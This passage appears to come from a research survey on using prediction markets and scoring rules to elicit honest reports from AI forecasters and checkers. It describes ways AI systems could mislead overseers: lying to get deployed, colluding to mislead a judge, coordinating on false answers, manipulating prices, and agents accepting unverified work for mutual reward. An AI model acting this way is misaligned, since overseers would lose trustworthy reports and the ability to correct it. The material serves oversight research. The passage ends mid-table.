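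Competition removes the scoring rule's reward for steering, but a forecaster may still have an outside stake in the decision. Suppose an overseer is choosing between its present AI system, which has a 0.5 probability of succeeding at a task, and a new one with a probability of 0.2. The new system is also one of two forecasters. If the overseer acts on the most favourable prediction, the new system only has to claim slightly more than 0.5 for itself to be chosen. It loses about 19.3 by doing so at b = 100, so it will lie if deployment is worth more than that to it.

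The overseer could average the two predictions instead. Against an honest rival, the new system would then have to claim more than 0.8 and lose at least 83.2. But the rival earns whatever the new system loses, and only if the overseer deploys the new system, so it has no reason to prevent that mistake. It might even raise its own prediction a little to make sure the new system is deployed.

### Whether competition survives collusion

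Like Edwards's schemes, Hudson's rule fails when all the participants collude, because their total payment is zero whether or not they lie. Even a very small shared stake in the decision then makes lying worthwhile. In the hospital example, a forecaster could earn 190.6 by reporting honestly while the other lies, but that gain doesn't motivate a forecaster that cares equally about the other's loss.

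A different version of the rule would not help. Hudson proved that any rule that treats all outcomes alike and keeps competing forecasters honest must have this form, apart from an optional amount added to each forecaster's payment that depends only on the others' predictions, not on the outcome. No rule of this kind can therefore penalize the whole group for being wrong. An LMSR does penalize the group if the overseer will settle the question regardless of its decision, since a coalition of all traders that moves the price from the true probability of 0.2 to 0.8 still expects to lose 83.2.

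One independent forecaster can protect the overseer in some cases. If two colluding forecasters falsely claim that extra care is harmful, a third that knows the truth can report it, get the patient treated and earn 190.6 at their expense. But if the colluders exaggerate the benefits of an option and the overseer acts on the most favourable prediction, the third forecaster can profit from the mistake but not prevent it. Hudson points out that cooperation can also help the overseer. If the overseer averages the predictions of three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others' lies, but if only one is lying, the rest can defeat it by working together.

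Copies of one model can still compete. In Hudson's experiments, the same network made both predictions, and training rewarded each prediction separately while treating the other as fixed. This was enough to discourage steering. But as with the marginal value mechanism, separate rewards would not be enough if the copies shared a goal, such as getting their model deployed.

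## What the bets are settled against

Trading losses restrain a dishonest participant only if the bets pay out according to the truth. The guarantees for proper scoring rules and the LMSR assume that the overseer will eventually observe the answer. If that never happens, something else has to settle the bets, and participants earn money by predicting that substitute. If a yes share pays some number r between 0 and 1 in place of the real outcome, a risk-neutral participant does best by moving the price to the r it expects, so the price is a good estimate of the truth only if r is too.

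### Outcomes that arrive late or only sometimes

Waiting for the real outcome is the safest choice, but a long wait distorts the price. Suppose a question resolves in five years and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar spent on shares now has to return $1.28 to match that. A participant that believes the answer is yes with probability 0.8 stops buying at a price of 0.63 and won't bet on no until the price passes 0.84. It doesn't trade at prices in between. The overseer can fix this by paying interest on the stakes. The wait is a harder problem for a developer that trains participants on their profits, because it needs the reward during training.

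Some outcomes also prevent payment. Lehmann describes a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and pays for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm would pay nobody, so respondents do best by reporting zero. In an LMSR market, participants would sell yes shares for the same reason, even without colluding, and nobody could profit by correcting the price. A question about whether an AI system will escape its developer's control has the same problem if an escape would end the participants' rewards.

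When checking is expensive, the overseer can rely on Lehmann's point that a fixed chance of being checked is enough to keep honesty the best policy. Take an overseer with twenty software changes that can afford to examine only one thoroughly. It runs an LMSR on each change, draws one at random after trading closes, settles that market by what the examination finds, and refunds all the other stakes. The best price for an honest trader stays the same, but the incentives shrink to a twentieth unless the overseer multiplies b by twenty:

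| | All checked, b = 100 | One in twenty, b = 100 | One in twenty, b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from moving the price from 0.5 to a belief of 0.8 | 19.3 | 0.96 | 19.3 |
| Expected cost of pushing the price from a true 0.2 to 0.8 | 83.2 | 4.2 | 83.2 |
| Stake needed to move the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 1,833 |
| Most the overseer can lose on all twenty | 1,386 | 69.3 | 1,386 |

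With the larger b, the overseer keeps the incentives and the subsidy the same but does nineteen fewer examinations. Participants need bigger stakes, but because only one bet will count, the overseer can accept the same 1,833 as security for all twenty.

The draw that selects changes for examination must not depend on their prices. If the overseer examined only changes priced between 0.2 and 0.8, because those looked uncertain, a group that wanted a dangerous change approved could push the price to 0.95, avoid an examination, and get its money back. The examination must also find the truth. If the participants know the software much better than the examiners do, they may be able to hide a flaw, and the result is then only the examiners' opinion.

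### A judge's verdict

In Hubinger's procedure, the judge's final opinion settles every bet, so participants have to predict what will persuade the judge. Suppose a participant knows that a change is unsafe but expects the judge to approve it with probability 0.9, even after hearing every rebuttal. At b = 100, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 has an expected profit of 36.8, while moving it to 0.1 to warn the overseer has an expected loss of 139. An honest participant that cares about its payment will therefore bet the same way as the dishonest ones, without any collusion.

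In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a way to use a judge's time sparingly, which he later reposted as *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020). Alice and Bob disagree about something, and Judy has neither the time nor the background to hear them out. She asks them to bet on what she would conclude. If one refuses, she treats the matter as settled. If each sees at least a two-thirds chance of winning, each will risk 2 to win 1. Judy takes both bets, collects 2 from the loser, pays 1 to the winner, and keeps 1 whatever she decides. She raises the stakes until Alice and Bob agree on the odds or her profit covers her time. If hearing the argument would cost her 60, she hears it only once each will risk 120 to win 60.

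Alice and Bob can bet on parts of the argument in the same way. In Christiano's example, they disagree about how many trees North America has. A false total requires a false figure for some country, then for some region, and eventually for a single hill, which Judy can check. They can also bet with minutes of Judy's attention instead of money. Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, no bet should exceed 1/√N of the total budget, so that luck does not decide who runs out. With 100 claims, each bet could be up to a tenth of the budget, so the bets could total ten times the time Judy has.

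This informal argument depends on someone being willing to bet on the truth. A commenter objected that on anything more complicated than a yes/no question, two AI experts could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that it can fail even on a yes/no question if both want the same wrong answer. He was relying on some experts wanting to defend the truth for its own sake.

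Judy also hears only disputes. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model that give the same wrong answer, their odds match and she never checks it. Even when they disagree, they have a reason to settle without her. If each expects to win with probability 0.6, calling her gives both of them unfavourable odds. Christiano expected them to do more research or ask another expert instead, but agreeing on a falsehood would avoid those odds just as well. Having Judy check one in twenty answers at random would catch some of these false agreements, provided that she reaches the right answer herself.

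### Later participants' reports

An overseer can do without both the outcome and the judge by settling bets against what later participants report. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe such a market. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and give a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k participants receive a flat fee. The overseer pays everyone else by comparing their reports with the final one, r. If participant t changes the estimate from q_{t−1} to q_t, it receives

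$$b\left[r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}\right].$$

This is the LMSR with yes shares that pay r and no shares that pay 1 − r. The proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium uses five assumptions:

1. Participants are rational and risk-neutral, and this is common knowledge.
2. They share a common prior.
3. Different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so later participants can work out from an honest report what its author had seen.
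4. Their evidence is conditionally independent, like Alice's and Bob's separate tests for the same fault.
5. Nobody's evidence is nearly worthless or nearly conclusive.

The final participant knows everything the earlier ones revealed and something more. If everyone is honest, your best guess of what a better-informed person will believe is what you believe now. In the earlier example, two tests are each right 80% of the time. Someone who believes 0.8 after the first test expects the second to raise the estimate to 0.94 with probability 0.68 and lower it to 0.5 with probability 0.32. The average is 0.8, so 0.8 is the best prediction of the next report.

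However, a participant's own report also influences the final one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the estimate starts at 0.5 and one participant's evidence points to either 0.49 or 0.99. The next participant has almost no evidence, and its report settles the bet. If the first participant's evidence points to 0.49, it earns almost nothing by reporting that honestly. If it falsely reports 0.99, the next participant believes it and reports about 0.99 too, which earns the first participant about 64 at b = 100.

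The k participants who receive the flat fee are there to limit a liar's influence, because each brings independent evidence. With tests that are right 80% of the time, the proven upper bound on a liar's influence on the expected final report shrinks by a fifth with each further test and falls below one percentage point after 21 tests.

Copies of one model are unlikely to provide 21 independent tests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The assumption of conditional independence also excludes the earlier example in which a security hole exists only if two modules are both flawed, because once we know there is no hole, a flaw in one module means the other is sound.

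### False agreement

Participants can also reach an equilibrium without reporting honestly. If they all expect one another to report 0.9 regardless of the evidence, none of them gains by reporting anything else. With b = 100 and an opening estimate of 0.5, the first participant then earns 36.8 and the other scored participants earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this makes false agreement unattractive, because most participants would earn more if everyone reported honestly.

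That argument works less well for participants that care about their combined payment. The total paid to the scored participants depends only on the opening estimate, the last scored report and r, and it is highest when everyone claims near-certainty. A coalition can therefore earn almost 69.3 by agreeing on either yes or no. Honest reporting would have earned about 36.8 if the evidence took the estimate only to 0.9. This is a collusion arbitrage, which an LMSR rules out for a coalition of all traders when the facts settle the bets.

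Some versions of the market are worse, such as one in which the overseer pays people sooner by comparing each report with the one a fixed number of steps later. If that number is even, participants can alternate between 0 and 1, so that each report contradicts the previous one and agrees with the one that settles its bet. The payments are then infinite. If reports have to stay between 0.01 and 0.99, each still earns 450 at b = 100. Settling every bet against the same final report prevents this. The overseer could also place k trusted participants at the end, if it has any who know enough to recognise a false answer.

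Shares in a self-resolving market have no fundamental value. An ordinary prediction market pays out according to whether an event happens, whatever the traders believe, but a share in a self-resolving market is worth whatever the last participants make it worth. Someone who knows the truth therefore can't profit by holding out against a group that will keep reporting the opposite.

*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a market in which experts discuss a scientific hypothesis in a chat and bet play money on it. A random draw then decides who wins, with the closing price as the probability of yes. A closing price of 0.9 is therefore a fair price for a yes share, and so is a closing price of 0.1, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

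Osipov and Osipov argue that participants can easily reach an equilibrium in which they share their evidence in the chat and trade as if the truth would settle the bets. The chat is useful because participants can't always infer each other's evidence from their probabilities. Suppose three explanations are equally likely, one expert has ruled out the second, and another has ruled out the third. Each gives the first a probability of 1/2. They stay at 1/2 if they see only each other's probabilities and assume that they have ruled out the same explanation, but they move to 1 if they tell each other what they found. However, the chat would also help a group of AI systems coordinate on a false answer, and the draw would reward them for it.

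### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts others

Rewarding participants for giving the same answer discourages those who know more from revealing it. Lehmann gives the example of a game that pays two players for putting the same label on a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably can't identify the species. Peer prediction instead pays a participant according to how much its answer helps someone else predict another participant's answer. Someone who reads "Iberian lynx" can guess that a less expert player wrote "lynx", so the better-informed player has less reason to hide what it knows.

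Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. A separate model, which they call the expert and which may be very weak, estimates the probability of participant t's answer, A_t. It then reads the answer from participant s, A_s, and estimates the probability again. Participant s receives

$$\ln P(A_t\mid A_s)-\ln P(A_t).$$

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, s earns 0.69, and if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, s loses 0.69. The overseer adds up these scores over all pairs of participants and all experts.

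When participants and experts share a common prior, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. With differing priors, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. The experts have to report their probabilities honestly. The theory includes a payment that rewards this, but the experiments assumed that small models would be honest.

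In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than Llama. Having SmolLM grade the answers directly worked less well, as did having a model with 7 billion parameters grade them.

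Other experiments compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance at telling the copies apart when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies more on what it reads because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading answer worsens its predictions more and earns a lower score.

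The results were less consistent across models and subjects. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than the deceptive one on 78.5% of questions, but with Qwen2.5 3B it did so on only 44.3%. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics but at −0.56 in general knowledge. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the deceptive ones were following an instruction to deceive, not trying to exploit the scoring rule. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a capable system that does try to exploit it.

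The method also had trouble with deceptive majorities. With four Llama 3.1 8B participants and Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest participants, but two or three scored above them. The smaller SmolLM-360M did better. Even with three deceivers, a participant usually gained by switching to honesty, although direct comparisons of honest and deceptive scores were mixed.

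Copies of a model could do better still by coordinating. On a question with four equally likely answers, two honest participants who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, agree 65% of the time. Each earns 0.36 on average for helping to predict the other. If the copies instead use some detail of the question's wording to pick the same arbitrary answer, an expert who still thinks they are honest raises the probability of a match from 0.25 to 0.65, so each copy earns 0.96. Once the expert learns that they always agree, each earns 1.39. The theorem does not cover such coordination, because it assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer.

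Peer prediction does protect against a cruder kind of collusion, in which the copies call every software change safe. The expert would learn to expect that answer before reading anything, and the copies' payments would fall to zero. To keep earning, the copies have to vary their answers in a way the expert can't predict, but they could still lie about the few changes that matter to them.

### Panels of AI resolvers

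Overseers could also have AI models decide what happened. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested this on 1,189 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi whose markets had closed in May 2025 or later. Three models received the same search results and answered yes or no. They were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which the text of the paper calls GPT-5 Nano and the results tables call GPT-4o. All are now old or small. Kota compared their answers with the exchange's own decisions:

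| Resolver | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.8% |
| OpenAI model | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 17.1% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 16.6% |
| Vote after reading one another's arguments | 23.9% |

The three models often misread the evidence in the same way, so their majority vote was wrong more often than the 9% or so expected from independent errors. One question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. All three found the planned cuts large enough but wrongly answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

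Most of the drop in accuracy was already there in the first round, before the models had seen one another's arguments. After reading the arguments, models changed 45 correct answers to wrong ones and 43 wrong answers to correct ones, a net loss of two. The paper's own counts therefore don't support Kota's claim that the result after discussion was poor because confident models talked others out of correct answers.

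Kota suggests sending doubtful questions to people. The majority was wrong 42% of the time when the three models disagreed, but only 2% of the time when they agreed with high average confidence, which happened on almost half of the questions. Disagreement alone is a weaker signal, since 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors came on questions where all three agreed.

Even random errors by the panel would distort a market. If the panel is wrong 17% of the time whatever the correct answer is, a participant certain that the answer is yes will move the price only to 0.83. Predictable errors are worse, because participants can profit by betting on them. When Llama gave a wrong answer in Kota's test, DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. If Llama had bet on its answers and DeepSeek had settled the bets, Llama would have won most of the bets it should have lost.

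When the trader and the resolver are the same model, the trader can use its own judgment to predict the resolver's decision. The closing price then mostly reflects the resolver's view, and an overseer may mistake it for independent confirmation. If the copies also share a stake outside the market, manipulation no longer costs them money. With honest resolution, pushing the price of a change that is probably unsafe from 0.2 to 0.8 has an expected cost of 83.2 at b = 100. If a copy settles the bet as yes, the same trade earns 138.6, and an honest participant that moves the price back to 0.2 loses that amount.

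## Whether AI traders collude or fail together in practice

In experiments up to late 2026, trading programs have learned to earn most of a cartel's extra profit without exchanging messages, and copies of one language model have made a market useless just by making the same mistakes. In many of these experiments, though, the market looked like a cartel but no trader was enforcing collusion, and that affects which remedies would work.

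### Restraint without communication

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the insiders in a version of Kyle's market with learning programs. In every period, two programs trade a new asset and are both given its value. They cannot communicate or identify whom they are trading against. Each uses Q-learning, a simple, decades-old form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from every possible order in every situation, where a situation consists of the asset's current value and the last period's value and price. It usually places the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the estimate based on the result. The random trials become rarer over time, and the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize.

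Two competing insiders move the expected price two thirds of the way to the true value. If they formed a cartel, they would move it only halfway and earn an eighth more. Dou and colleagues score the profits of AI trading programs on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level. With little noise trading, the programs averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, meaning their profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

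They earned this by trading less on what they knew, which made the price less informative. Dou and colleagues measure informativeness as the variance of the informed orders divided by the variance of the noise orders. Each unit ordered moves the price by a nearly fixed amount in this market, so a score of 0.75 implies informed orders about an eighth smaller than under competition and a price about 23% less informative. A full cartel would make the price 44% less informative.

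### Punishment and bad luck

With little noise, the programs discouraged aggressive trading by punishing it. When one traded harder, the price moved further than it did when both traded cautiously, and both traded aggressively in the next period, which lowered both their profits. To show this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to the noise trading. A very small order didn't affect what the programs did next. Several larger orders, of quite different sizes, all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading, followed by a weaker one in the next period. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

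When there is a lot of noise, the price reveals too little about the other program for this to work, but profits were still above the competitive level because of a bias in how the programs learn. Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders happen to buy. The price jumps and the program loses heavily. It lowers its estimate of what large orders earn and stops placing them, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit, repeats the order, and soon learns that its estimate was too high. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than estimates that are too high. Luck affects large orders more, so the programs gradually give them up.

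In this case, the programs colluded without any threat of punishment. When Dou and colleagues forced one to trade harder for a single period, it earned more, and its rival carried on as before. The researchers call a cartel held together by punishment "artificial intelligence" and one produced by the learning bias "artificial stupidity".

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is fair when deciding whom to blame, but it matters less to an overseer, who gets a less informative price with or without an agreement.

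The remedy depends on the cause. Using a fresh copy of the model for every trade would prevent punishment, which requires a record of past prices, but it would not remove the learning bias, which is already in the estimates each copy starts with.

It is unclear whether an overseer should expect AI traders to collude or to fail together. Dou and colleagues built a market with investors who ignore news and trade against any move away from the asset's long-run average, and a market maker that cares about its own inventory. They proved that punishment cannot sustain a cartel when such investors are scarce and the market maker mainly wants an accurate price, as in Kyle's original model. The learning bias still appeared under those conditions, at every level of noise they tried.

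An LMSR differs from both versions. Other traders can see exactly how far each trade moves the price, so noise does not hide a trader that stops colluding, and the others could punish it. But there is less collusion for punishment to protect, because a coalition of all the traders earns the most by moving the closing price to its shared belief. The learning bias could carry over to an LMSR more easily than punishment. In the first section's example, a trader that believes 0.8 and moves the price there gains 47.0 or loses 91.6, while one that stops at 0.7 gains 33.6 or loses 51.1. A program that learns by trial and error could give up the honest trade after a few large losses. Dou and colleagues did not test an LMSR, so this is a guess.

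### More traders, and traders paid before resolution

Adding informed traders generally weakened the effect in these simulations, but the number needed to restore competition differs between models. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, simulated 100 traders with an even simpler learning rule and still found that prices were often not competitive, even though traders did not punish each other. He contrasts this with a 2022 study by Cartea and co-authors, in which five competitors were enough to restore competition. Traders in that study held back together only if they used the same learning algorithm and started learning at the same time. Copies of one model that a developer trains together would meet both conditions.

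Traders can also learn to distort a price because their holdings are valued at that price. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker that chooses how strongly trades move the price and a trader that chooses how much to buy or sell. Each tries to increase the value of its cash and holdings at the current price. If they hold any of the asset between them, a higher price raises their combined wealth. Foscari and colleagues proved that when both use a standard method of gradual improvement, they push the price ever further above its fundamental value without communicating.

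A bet that settles on the facts removes this motive, because each share eventually pays 1 or 0. The motive returns if a developer can't wait for the facts and rewards participants on the market value of their unsettled shares. In an LMSR with b = 100, a trader that pushes the price of yes from 0.5 to 0.95 pays 230 for 294 shares. Those shares are worth 280 at the new price, so the trader shows a profit of about 49 whether or not the answer is yes. It could show the same profit by pushing the price of no to 0.95.

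### Testing whether anyone enforces a cartel

High profits don't prove that traders are punishing one another, as the learning bias shows. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, therefore test for punishment directly. They copy a running market, including every participant's history and all future random numbers. In one copy, they force a participant to deviate from the apparent collusion for one period, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two copies. Because the copies are otherwise the same, any difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the forced move, apart from some randomness in how the models run.

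Tran and Yu used this test in Kyle's market and in a game where two firms repeatedly set prices. In the pricing game, for example, both firms charge 1.81, and in one copy Tran and Yu make the first firm charge 1.63. If the second firm then also charges 1.63, it has matched the cut in full. A firm that maximizes only its current profit would match about 30 to 45% of a cut, so Tran and Yu count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the firm that made it.

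A trader can look collusive because of a habit that has nothing to do with its rival. Tran and Yu score trading on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, with lower scores for more aggressive trading. If two traders in Kyle's market always order a number of units equal to the asset's value, they score −1.7 by this formula when noise trading is as variable as the asset's value, 1.2 when it is twice as variable and 2.6 when it is four times as variable. The same habit therefore looks more aggressive than competition in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the other two.

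In the pricing game, Q-learning programs punished price cuts. They answered a cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money. In Kyle's market, their trading was 0.86 of the way from competition to a cartel, but they did not punish deviations. The rival never reacted when a program was forced to deviate, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs that cared only about the current period, and so had no reason to fear punishment, restrained their trading even more. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu let the programs also learn from orders they had not placed. With very little noise, the rival did respond weakly to a deviation, but deviating was still profitable. This fits the theory of Dou and colleagues, since Tran and Yu's trading market had none of the investors who ignore news.

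### What language models learn from their training partners

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. What a model learned depended on its training partner.

Models that trained against copies of themselves learned fixed strategies. In Kyle's market, some runs settled on placing an order equal to the asset's value. When the noise was twice the value's standard deviation, they earned about as much as a cartel would, but they traded the same way with no rival present. In the pricing game, the model learned to price half a unit above its cost, which was close to the competitive price, and did not respond when its rival cut prices.

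Next, Tran and Yu trained the model against a scripted rival that always copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high because the rival would match any cut. When the model then competed against a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither would have punished a price cut, and a firm that cut its price by 10% gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit, but the models had learned in training not to cut prices.

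Another scripted rival cheated by undercutting the monopoly price in about half of all periods, unless the model had started a price war. The model learned to match each cut. Two copies of this model also charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profit, but this time, when one copy cut its price by 10%, the other responded fully, and the first lost the equivalent of 18% of one period's profit. The model had learned to match cuts because doing so was profitable against a cheater, and the same behavior happened to enforce a cartel between copies.

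This happened in four of nine training runs, narrowly in two of them, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 14% to 79%. Enforcement was also weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. No language model learned on its own to start the price war that would have stopped the cheater, though starting one would have been profitable. In each run, the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, too rarely to learn from. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into the training, the model learned them, but in three of four runs it used them only in situations like those where they had been inserted.

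These results give some support to Christiano's argument that training on immediate results doesn't reward a truce. Models rewarded only for current-period results went back to roughly competitive prices against both scripted rivals. But the Q-learning programs showed that immediate rewards don't remove a learning bias. And a developer who trains participants for long-term profit against a mix of rivals could unintentionally teach them to retaliate.

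Tran and Yu also tested thirteen language models using prompts alone. No trader punished a rival unless its instructions told it to, and GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, traded at about the competitive level. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and some open-weight models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could send messages, about four in five messages proposed acting together, but no trader enforced the proposals.

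An overseer that reads its participants' messages could therefore raise many false alarms and still miss a pair that enforces a cartel without mentioning it. The copying test is more direct, and an overseer that runs the participants itself could use it more easily than a financial regulator. The overseer might force one participant to correct a wrong price and see whether the others punish it. But the test covers only single-period deviations, so it could miss participants that punish only repeated deviations.

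### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An overseer that finds participants covering for one another could change their incentives, replace one of them, or erase their memories. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) compared these remedies using three recent models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The models checked each other's work on code, a task closer to ordinary AI oversight than to a market.

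In each episode, two agents each test a piece of code and decide whether it has a bug. They exchange short messages, then each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters and the channel carries 200 at a time, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. But an agent earns 10 points when its own verdict is correct and another 10 when its partner's is. Since most of the work is good, accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

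He saved 15 pairs per model once they had colluded twice, then restarted each pair from the saved point under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes that were collusive:

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
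| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Afterwards, the agents' records of earlier episodes kept it going.

Replacing one agent only partly stopped the collusion. With the reward off, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent went on accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward on, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when Cahyono replaced both agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Mixing models, as Drexler advises, therefore gave little protection here while the incentive lasted. Starting every task without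 memories, as he also advises, worked much better, but the reset had to be complete. Deleting only one record (the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts) stopped the collusion in one of nine combinations of model and deleted record.

"Collusion" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. The agents were breaking a rule that made useful work impossible, and they were rewarded for accurate verdicts. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through the channel and planted faulty work, colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. In a smaller trial with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked the agents whether the complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if an agent truthfully answered no, but no colluding agent lied in 60 answers. The agents accepted weaker evidence than the rule required, and they kept doing so after the rule no longer blocked useful work. This is very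 different from plotting to hide errors, but it could still hurt an overseer who relies on the agents to check each other.

Cahyono also tested GPT-6-Luna in two market settings, a pricing game and an auction. Neither gave a usable result, because even fresh agents did not compete reliably, so he could not tell lasting collusion from repetition.

These experiments leave a large gap at the level of capability that matters most to Drexler and Yudkowsky. The newest models checked code, GPT-5.5 traded without any training for the market, and the models Tran and Yu trained had at most 4 billion parameters. None of the experiments gave strong models of late 2026 a long-term stake in a false price and then varied how well they could communicate. Yudkowsky expects coordination among systems that can predict one another by reasoning, and we can learn little about such systems from a program that needs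 millions of periods to learn restraint.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Participants can also fail together without any strategy, by making the same mistake. Payment rules don't help in that case. A trader loses money on an honest mistake, but if every other trader makes the same one, nobody is left to profit from correcting the price.

The effective number of forecasters measures how serious this is. Suppose N forecasters all make errors of variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

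$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{N}.$$

The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

$$n=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

By this formula, the ten honest Llama 3.1 8B traders that Begin and colleagues tested, with an error correlation of 0.70, were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more traders hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here.

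Begin and colleagues had the copies trade on TruthfulQA questions, which cover popular misconceptions and had one right and one wrong answer each. The copies took turns trading for three rounds, and a fixed rule turned each copy's stated confidence into a bet. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest copies got between 66.0% and 69.6% of the questions right, and accuracy did not consistently rise with market size. On many questions, the copies were either all right or all wrong.

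In the paper's main comparison, a market of ten copies scored 67.6% and one copy answering alone scored 70.2%. The gap is too small to show that the market did harm, since the market's margin of error is 5.2 points. The paper's results also list this market as having one malicious trader, although its text describes all ten as honest. Two other tests with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so the safer conclusion is that ten copies did no better than one. The copies were also poor traders, since they usually reported a confidence of 90% or more whether or not they were right.

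Part of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a step in turning a language model into an assistant. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, before and after this step. The error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, but ten copies of it went from being worth 1.9 independent forecasters to 1.3, so there was less to gain from combining them.

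Using different models helps more than adding copies. Across four families of small models from 2024 or earlier, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are worth 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues estimate that mixing Llama and Qwen2.5 raises this number from about 1.4 to 2.3, but they seem to count only pairs of different models. In a market with five copies of each, 20 of the 45 pairs would still be copies, and the formula gives about 1.9. These correlations come from models that answered alone, so we don't know how much more accurate a mixed market would be.

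Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without adding more models. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference within the margin of error. Making the copies' answers more random also lowered the correlation, but past a certain point it made the answers worse.

All these figures come from small models and questions with two possible answers. The correlation may also be higher on TruthfulQA than on other questions, because TruthfulQA tests misconceptions that the models learned from similar text. The strongest models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes on such questions, but an overseer needs to know whether they make the same mistakes as each other on the hard ones.

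### Markets with mostly malicious traders

Begin and colleagues also told some of the copies to work out the true answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which the copies read one another's arguments before giving final answers:

| Honest and malicious copies | Accuracy of the market | Accuracy of the debate |
|---|---|---|
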